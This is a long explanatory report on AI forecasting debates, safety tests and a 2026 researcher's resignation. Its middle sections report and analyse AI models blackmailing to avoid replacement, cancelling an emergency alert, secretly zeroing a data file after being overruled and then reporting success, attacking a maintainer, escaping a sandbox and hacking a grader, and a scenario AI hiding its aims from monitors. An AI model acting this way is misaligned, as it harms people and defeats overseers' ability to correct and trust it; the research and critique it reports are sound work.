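Their policy proposals follow from this view of control. Nonproliferation aims to prevent a catastrophe by restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would concentrate power and leave society exposed if a model leaked or somebody else built one. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand misuse and accidents. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter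 can still catch the fraud. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be normal. A legal scholar reviewing the essay for Jotwell pointed out that this warning is not an argument against laws on present harms such as deepfakes and job losses.

*AI 2027* suggests a serious objection to this view of control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to trust a system with important work only after it has proved reliable on less important work. In the scenario, Agent-4 gains power this way, by performing well while hiding its aims. Limiting its access would still help, but the company would have to keep those limits after months of excellent results, with a competitor close behind.

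*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, makes a simpler objection. It accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this does not make AI continuous with past technologies. A slow start is compatible with both accounts, so it is weak evidence for either.

### Headlines about a moving date

The press paid more attention to *AI 2027* than to Narayanan and Kapoor's paper. In June 2025 *Prospect* called their paper "important, if much less hyped", and presented *AI 2027* as a prediction of what would happen within two years.

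When Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later, the press covered the change too. The Guardian wrote "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Inc's headline began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". This is wrong even as a summary of the scenario, in which superintelligence arrives in 2027 and extinction comes later, in only one of the two endings.

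The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It complained that several outlets had compared its old most likely year with a new median, which makes a delay look longer than it is. Some had also attributed to Kokotajlo a prediction that used Lifland's more cautious assumptions. The group admitted that it had not displayed its old medians or new most likely year very prominently.

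The forecasts themselves moved back during 2025 and then forward again:

| When they made the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
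| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | During 2027 |

AGI here means AI that is better than top human experts at virtually everything. An automated coder is good enough that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same test for the whole research staff, which makes it a harder milestone.

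Some of the 2025 delay came from correcting the team's forecasting model, but the later shift came mostly from new results. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cited faster progress on METR's tests and the quality of a new model from Anthropic. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added estimates of how much AI was speeding up programmers. The forecast ranges were still very wide. Lifland gave an automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 90% chance only by 2070.

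The largest change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. They now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down, and gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

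That update deserves some caution, because less than three months earlier the chance of such an acceleration by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the team's model. Either progress had sped up remarkably, or the model or METR's estimate was wrong. Lifland and colleagues said they had published quickly and might have made mistakes, but thought these were very unlikely to change their main conclusions.

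The revisions alone shouldn't much damage the authors' credibility, since good forecasters change their forecasts when the evidence changes. The 2025 delay was also small compared with Kokotajlo's earlier revisions. His median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, and he moved it to 2030 that November. But his median for an automated coder moved by two years between January and August 2026, which makes it too unstable to plan around.

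The authors also share the blame for the headlines. They put a single year in their title and waited until 22 November 2025 to add a prominent note that it was only the most likely one. Pinker mocked the 2027 date a year later, about two weeks after they had returned to it. Their current forecast is also bolder. The original scenario was already faster than they expected when they published it, so if 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, that will count against them more than a miss would have under the original scenario.

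### What both teams agree on

In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland published a joint statement in Asterisk with the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who had brought them together. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists eleven points. It grew out of a workshop where some of the group spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

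Both teams agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, meaning systems that can do almost everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that such systems would not be normal if they came within the next decade. Kapoor and Narayanan think building them will require long practice in the real world, which would limit the speed of progress. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research.

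Their agreement on policy is more relevant to whether AI risk is neglected. Both teams called alignment unsolved and wanted more investment in it, but did not want society to rely on it alone. They opposed giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems, and supported independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Both also thought a secret burst of AI-driven progress could be catastrophic. People can therefore disagree by decades about when superintelligence will arrive and still agree that alignment research deserves more support.

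The forecasters all expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but if mathematics counts as science, that prediction failed within a year. They also thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* forecasters have since become much less confident of that.

### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. He concluded in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, he expected whatever the leaders promised in six months to take six to eighteen months.

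| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Software task AI can complete with 80% reliability, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
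| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

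The revenue figures are annualised: they project a company's current sales over a full year. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given such a breakthrough only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The 2054 date, which came from a survey that more than 1,000 researchers answered in December 2024, was almost three decades too late.

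Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, had a similar experience. In January 2026 she forecast that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she reported that a model released soon afterwards had already reached about 12 hours, up from 5 hours for the best model at the time of her forecast. The 12-hour estimate was rough, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, but she already considered her forecast much too conservative.

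Todd has a personal stake in his verdict that almost everyone underestimated AI. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on reducing risks from AI. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the industry's hype, so the verdict also vindicates him. In his favour, he published his own misses and said that his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 might prove too high.

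AI Forecast Ledger, a website that tracks the most prominent predictions about AI, reports a worse record. By August 2026 its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its twelve forecasts, and only one of the five had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and the prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90% of code that year.

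The two scorecards differ partly because the website covers a selection of bold claims, which often fail. They also differ because the website counts a prediction that comes true nine months late as a miss, while Todd counts it as a small error. His method is better for judging whether people misread the direction and speed of progress, but the missed deadlines are more useful for deciding whether to act on a company's promised date.

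### Fast models in a slow economy

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. For example, they had expected AI to score 85% on a test of fixing real software problems by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly ahead of their forecast.

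The scenario covers about 33 months, from its publication to the end of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same progress would take about 51 months, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. By August 2026 the forecasters had raised their estimate of the pace to 70–90%. They graded their own work, but they published the individual predictions and results, so readers can check them.

Research inside AI companies matters most to the scenario's timing, but the estimates of AI's speed-up that Lifland and colleagues compared in August differ widely. A METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought the true figure was higher because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up at about four times, which was probably an overestimate. Kokotajlo's best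 guess was a factor of two. METR's more recent estimate for Anthropic suggests that the low figures understate AI's effect, since overall progress also depends on computing power and is harder to speed up than coding.

These figures also bear on *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter that AI was nowhere close to improving itself without people, a claim that now looks much less secure. They also said that their thesis would be more likely to be wrong if AI achieved such self-improvement, so this is a fair test of their view, though it is still unresolved.

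The mathematical breakthroughs are a weaker test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because their claim is about adoption. They never predicted that capabilities would stop improving, and they said in advance that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their thesis. By the same reasoning, a disappointing model does not confirm the thesis, although some supporters treated GPT-5 as confirmation after OpenAI released it in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor called that reaction strange.

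They have done better on the wider economy. Todd found no large effects on economic output or employment by October 2026, as he and most other forecasters had expected. AI use at work has grown faster than people predicted, but its share of tasks is still small, at 5.7%. One of the failed predictions on the website also fits their argument. Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021, but hospitals still employ them.

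Both camps can cite the adoption figures as support. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that people have adopted AI at unprecedented speed, which suggests lower barriers than in the past. The lack of large economic effects could mean that integration is slow, or it could be the start of a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend time and money reorganising before the gains appear. Distinguishing these explanations will take several more years of data, and Kokotajlo expects to know before then whether he was right about superintelligence.

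The adoption argument is also weakest for research inside AI companies, which is the most worrying part of *AI 2027*. A hospital that introduces AI has to satisfy regulators, insurers and doctors, but an AI company can use its own model for research without anyone else's permission. Progress could therefore accelerate inside a few companies while the rest of the economy looks normal, as it does in the scenario until mid-2027. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that powerful systems need feedback from the real world, which a company cannot get just by improving the systems' design.

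### What speed says about danger

After the last 18 months, no one can reasonably argue that AI is far from original mathematics or that it contributes almost nothing to AI research. But a forecaster who correctly predicted rapid progress in 2026 could still be wrong about 2027, because *AI 2027* depends on automated research accelerating far beyond anything yet seen.

None of the forecasts that Todd scored concerned what an advanced system would try to do. A proof of a Millennium Prize problem would not reveal whether the model that produced it would accept or resist correction. The successful predictions in *AI 2027* give some reason to trust its authors about capabilities, but they do not confirm the part of the story in which Agent-4 turns against its makers. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had not agreed on what goals such systems would develop.

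They also said their story would be more hopeful if the systems that automate research still did most of their thinking in honest, readable English, because people would then find it much easier to notice bad aims. In the scenario, Agent-3 and its successors stop reasoning in words and use an internal code that people cannot read.

Speed does add to the danger in one respect, because supervisors have to keep up. In the scenario, people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one day, so they rely on weaker AI to check it. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in audits and monitoring depends on someone having the time to do them and the authority to act on the results. Faster research inside AI companies makes that less likely, even if the models' aims turn out to be harmless.

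## The 2025 blackmail test and what it showed about risk

Forecasts of AI capabilities don't cover what AI would try to do. Researchers can study this by placing existing models in invented situations and recording how they act. The best-known experiment of this kind first appeared in the safety document that Anthropic published with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

### An invented company

Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. Some emails implied that the company was about to take the model offline and replace it, and others implied that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often tried to stop the replacement by threatening to reveal the affair.

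Anthropic's model attempted blackmail when its only other choice was to accept being replaced. BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* reported that, given more options, the model showed a "strong preference" for ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic called such extreme behaviour "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models. The company saw no major new risk, because such situations rarely arise and the model was not good at acting against human values on its own.

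In June Anthropic reported a larger study of 16 models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, gave the results for five of them:

| Model | Developer | Runs that ended in blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
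| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

In a more extreme scenario, a model could cancel an emergency alert and leave a company executive to die. Most models did so when they faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans. Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived" and even less likely than the blackmail scenario.

The researchers wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real workplaces usually offer other options. But models from different companies behaved so similarly that the researchers took this as a sign of a fundamental risk from models that act on their own, rather than a result of any one company's training.

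A rate of 96% is compatible with the word "rare". The 96% is the share of runs that ended in blackmail once the researchers had put the model in this position. How often blackmail would happen in real use also depends on how often an agent gets into such a position:

P(blackmail) = P(such a situation) × P(blackmail in that situation)

Suppose that one office task in ten million leads to a situation like this. Few users would ever see blackmail, but if agents handled a billion tasks a day, they would blackmail somebody almost a hundred times a day. These numbers are made up, and the experiment cannot provide real ones because the researchers wrote the situation themselves.

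### What the headlines left out

The BBC's headline did not mention a test, and neither did Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it*. The Fox Business article opened by claiming that the model has the ability to blackmail developers and "isn't afraid to use it". Nolan's (2025) headline, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, referred to a fictional engineer and a fictional affair. Axios' headline, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), was more accurate because it described only an ability.

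The articles were more careful than their headlines. Fox Business explained that the company was fictional and the emails fabricated, and the BBC reported that the model had only two choices. Nolan called the May experiment "highly engineered" and quoted the researchers' caveats at length. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, called the blackmail one of the document's most entertaining details and found the media attention unsurprising.

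People who read only the headlines missed that the researchers had invented the victim and removed the other ways to avoid replacement, that the model preferred ethical methods when it had them, and that no such blackmail had come to light in ordinary use. A headline such as "AI models blackmail fictional boss when researchers leave them no other way to avoid replacement" would have been accurate and still alarming enough to publish.

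A year later, Vermes (2026) left out some of these details in *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, writing that the model had blackmailed "a human user" during testing. She also accused Anthropic of turning its model's bad behaviour into hype. The company's motives don't change what the models did, but they are a good reason for outsiders to examine the method.

### Lessons from a chimp

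Some of the most detailed criticism came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compared research on AI "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and impressed researchers by signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from his own chimpanzee, Nim. He recorded and counted everything Nim signed, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", 16 signs long, was a repeated demand for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

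Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming also relies too much on striking anecdotes. In one famous example, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and lied to him about being blind. People who repeat the story rarely mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. This criticism applies more to the May blackmail story, which spread as a tale about one engineer, than to the June study, which reported blackmail rates for many models.

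Another complaint is that studies often lack control conditions, which could rule out simpler explanations. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. The result may show only that models follow instructions. Similarly, a model told both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down may waver between the two, and researchers may report this as resistance to shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model might waver in the same way when choosing between two desserts, which nobody would consider an existential risk.

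They apply this argument to the blackmail study. According to the study's own supplementary material, the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. They conclude that the study reveals little about how often models would resort to blackmail in a less contrived setting. Anthropic's own comparison from May supports this conclusion, since giving the model more options changed what it did.

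Summerfield and colleagues also object to describing models as if they had intentions, as Anthropic's researchers did when they wrote that models were "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". A model can play many roles, and an actor who plays a gangster convincingly may be harmless offstage. They add that much of this research comes from a small community that already expects very powerful AI soon, which makes groupthink likely. They say they want stronger evidence because they take existential risk seriously.

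Defenders of the blackmail test reply that it was a stress test, deliberately contrived to find out how a model can fail, not how often it does. Summerfield and colleagues answer that a single failure can be a fluke. A tennis player who wrongly calls one serve out may be cheating or may be mistaken, and only repeated observation can show which. They also reject the idea that catastrophic stakes justify accepting weaker evidence of scheming.

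In the June study, several companies' models repeatedly resorted to blackmail without being told to, so the result was not a fluke. This refutes the claim that safety training makes models refuse to do serious harm whatever the circumstances. It does not establish a general tendency to scheme, and Summerfield and colleagues are right that high stakes do not make the evidence for one any stronger. High stakes can, however, justify precautions while the evidence is still weak, as Huw Price's risk management rule implies.

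The comparison with an actor is also less reassuring for a model that can send email, because if it had access to a real account while playing a villain, it would send its threats to a real person.

### Why the models did it

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) partly confirmed the role-playing explanation in *Teaching Claude Why*. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations in which the model did not use tools such as email. They think that in the unfamiliar test setting, the model treated its instructions as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. It misbehaved more often when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude, and less often after the researchers trained it on stories about well-behaved AIs.

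Kutasov and colleagues then compared ways to fix the problem. These are average results for Claude Sonnet 4 in three tests, which offered it chances to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| Extra training | Runs with harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values | About 3% |
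| Nearly three times as much of that material | About 1% |
| A much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised people facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

Showing the model the reasons for the right action helped much more than showing it the action, which helped only a little. The last row is the most encouraging because its conversations looked nothing like the tests, so the model had probably learned something more general than how to pass them.

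Training a model on scenarios that resemble a test can improve its score without stopping it from misbehaving elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero this way, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test. A score of zero on a famous test is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the model also does well on tests its developers did not train it for.

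### Later models and real incidents

Some of the 2025 researchers tested newer models from six companies the following summer. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that secretly changed code, helped a user commit fraud, mislabelled data, or coached people to disclose confidential information. All of this happened in simulations, and the researchers warned that they had deliberately searched for failures.

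In one scenario, an AI agent at a laboratory objected to an experiment, and the project leader overruled it. As the agent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a data file with zeros so that the experiment would have no effect, then reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted the change only when the leader asked direct questions. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 trials, 11 times secretly. One other model interfered secretly once. The remaining ten never interfered secretly in a combined 200 trials, though most sometimes interfered openly.

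Lynch and colleagues addressed several earlier criticisms. They ran each model repeatedly, published the transcripts and distinguished secret sabotage from open disobedience. But a model that never sabotaged the experiment in its 20 runs could still have a true sabotage rate of up to about 16%. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether suspecting a test affected its behavior.

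By then an AI agent had also tried to coerce someone outside a laboratory. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. This incident shows that an AI agent can attempt coercion in real use, but one case cannot show how common such behaviour is.

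Other models have caused trouble outside their tests. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, including one in which Claude wrongly submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic found that these cases had minimal effects.

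### Low risk, for now

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require AI systems that can undermine human control, have a propensity to do so, and are used in a setting that gives them the opportunity. The blackmail test is mainly evidence about propensity, because the researchers provided the opportunity and the model needed little capability beyond being able to write a threatening email.

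Taking control from people would be much harder. An AI system would have to hide its actions from monitors, carry out long plans and survive attempts to shut it down. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of this kind. Agents lost track of long tasks, and models that tried to deceive people in laboratory tests usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

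Part of that assessment is already out of date. At the time, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. The strongest agents now often finish tasks that take a person a day or more. Bengio and colleagues also warned that models had become better at recognising tests, so developers might release a model without noticing its dangerous abilities. They found too little evidence to say whether the behaviour seen so far would develop into a loss of control.

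Anthropic's estimate of the risk from its own models has risen slightly. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that the company's summer 2025 models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions as "very low, but not fully negligible". Those models included Claude Opus 4, which was used in the original blackmail test. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low, citing the models' limited capabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted.

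METR published its view of the new rating that October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low. Their main reason was again the models' limited capabilities, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples the company had withheld from the public version.

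The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. These conditions made the review less independent than a full outside investigation, but they are more likely to have softened its criticism than exaggerated it.

A model might fail to cause a catastrophe because it is unable to, because it has no inclination to, or because people would stop it. METR's reassurance rests mostly on inability. It is good evidence that today's models are not about to take over, and in that sense the danger is overblown today, though a headline about blackmail can easily give the opposite impression.

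But limited capability is the protection AI companies are working hardest to remove, and recent forecasts suggest it could disappear within a few years. If the other two protections have not improved by then, the current argument that the risk is low would no longer hold. This is the best argument that the problem is neglected relative to the future risk, although that also depends on how much people are already working on it.

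The risk would not necessarily become high, because alignment training may improve as fast as capabilities do. The results of Kutasov and colleagues give some reason for hope. Jurkovic and colleagues objected that Anthropic could not yet show that its models were aligned, but this does not show that the models were dangerous.

There may also be less time than the "low" rating suggests. In November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI that automates AI research and was based on much more access to Anthropic's data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

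Some of the research is also easier before models become more capable. Current models sometimes write that they may be in a test, and one that sabotaged an experiment revealed this when asked the right questions. Researchers can use such mistakes, which a more capable model might make less often, to learn which kinds of monitoring work.

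## The September 2026 resignation and the warning of extinction by 2030

METR's "low" rating covered the models Anthropic had in the summer of 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at the company, resigned because of what he expected to come next. His resignation post drew more than 150 million views in two days, and many headlines presented it as his own forecast that AI could kill everyone by 2030.

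### Five days in September

Coxon had worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He spent most of that time at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he used the social network X to accuse both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe" AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said they carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

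Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed within a day. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Two other Anthropic safety researchers also backed Coxon's account.

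On 9 September Coxon appeared on CNN with Anderson Cooper. According to TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026), he said that present AI was no threat to civilisation but that the speed of its improvement frightened him. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

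Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. On 12 September he published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span. The headline overstates this, since endorsing a slower pace is not the same as slowing down.

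The published audience figures differ mainly because the count was still rising. *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) reported 115 million views on 9 September, and *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reported over 150 million the next day. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint, and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg also wrote of "over 100 million accounts", but X counts repeat views by the same person, so the number of people was smaller.

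Coxon's argument was not new, so Lichtenberg looked to changes in the audience to explain why it drew so much attention. Opposition to data centres had hardened since the spring, and people were more willing to believe the worst of the industry. He also suggested an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

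Pressure for a slowdown was building before he resigned. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed an open letter. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) described it as a request for tools to slow AI if necessary. On 4 September, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), legislators asked the leading laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify.

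### How a belief became a prediction

Coxon's most quoted sentence was about what his colleagues believed "could" happen "by the end of the decade". Some publications kept both the attribution and the uncertainty. Overton (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher quits over AI safety fears*, put the whole sentence in the headline. Fortune (2026) was more cautious than Coxon, attributing the belief to "some working on AI development".

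Other publications left out the colleagues. Kanchwala's headline in *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* (2026) began with the second half of the sentence and named only Coxon. TMZ reported that Coxon believed it himself, and Forlini's headline attributed it to him with the word "claims". TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) omitted both his colleagues and the date, and the missing date made it one of the calmer versions.

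Marcus, a sceptic, dropped the word "could" from the warning when he wrote in a headline that AI "is not going to kill all humans by 2030". Neither Coxon nor Hubinger had said that it would. Someone who puts the risk at 10% thinks humanity has a 90% chance of surviving. Another critic's essay, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, treated an estimate of the danger as a threat to cause it.

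Samrat X and Sharma wrongly attributed Hubinger's 10% to Coxon. A reader who combines that figure with Coxon's date gets a 10% chance of extinction by 2030, which neither man wrote. Hubinger's estimate covers the decade to September 2036. If he had meant exactly 10%, spread evenly over the ten years, the chance of extinction before the end of 2030 would be a little over 4%. It would be lower if he expects the danger to grow as systems improve, and higher if he expects superintelligence within two or three years.

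The headlines were right that Coxon was alarmed. Marcus reports that he told Cooper the human species might not be here in five years. He also told the Wall Street Journal that events could slip beyond human control by the end of 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. He clearly shared the fear he was reporting among his colleagues, but headlines that leave them out change what readers have to judge. If many of the people building a technology think it could kill everyone, that is important news even if they are mistaken, whereas a warning from one 27-year-old mainly raises the question of how he would know.

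### What Coxon was in a position to know

Coxon could testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic said to each other. Marcus, who thinks the extinction scenario is absurd, valued the post for this reason and defended Coxon against false claims that he was an entry-level employee and a political operative. Hubinger's use of "we" supports Coxon's account, as do the statements from his colleagues.

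The evidence is weaker on how widespread the belief is. Marcus assumed it was common but not universal. Coxon told the Journal that many OpenAI staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, so "the people building AI" cannot have meant all of them. The people at Anthropic who publicly confirmed his account were mostly safety researchers, and an engineer who considered the risk negligible had little reason to speak up. The same selection effect makes the results of a poll of safety leaders so alarming.

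Coxon did not expose any particular wrongdoing, although Axios called him a whistleblower in its headline. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. Forlini complained that he named no project to stop and proposed no law, and quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Forlini also thought his vagueness might make it easier for other researchers to speak up without evidence of misconduct.

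He also could not establish the probability of extinction. Researchers who train language models can see how fast the models are improving, but not what goals a superintelligence would have or whether it could kill eight billion people. When CNN asked him how extinction might happen, he pointed to an incident at OpenAI that summer. Ball wrote that the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had, since anyone who read the news could have told the same story.

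OpenAI was testing agents in what it thought was a sealed environment when they escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

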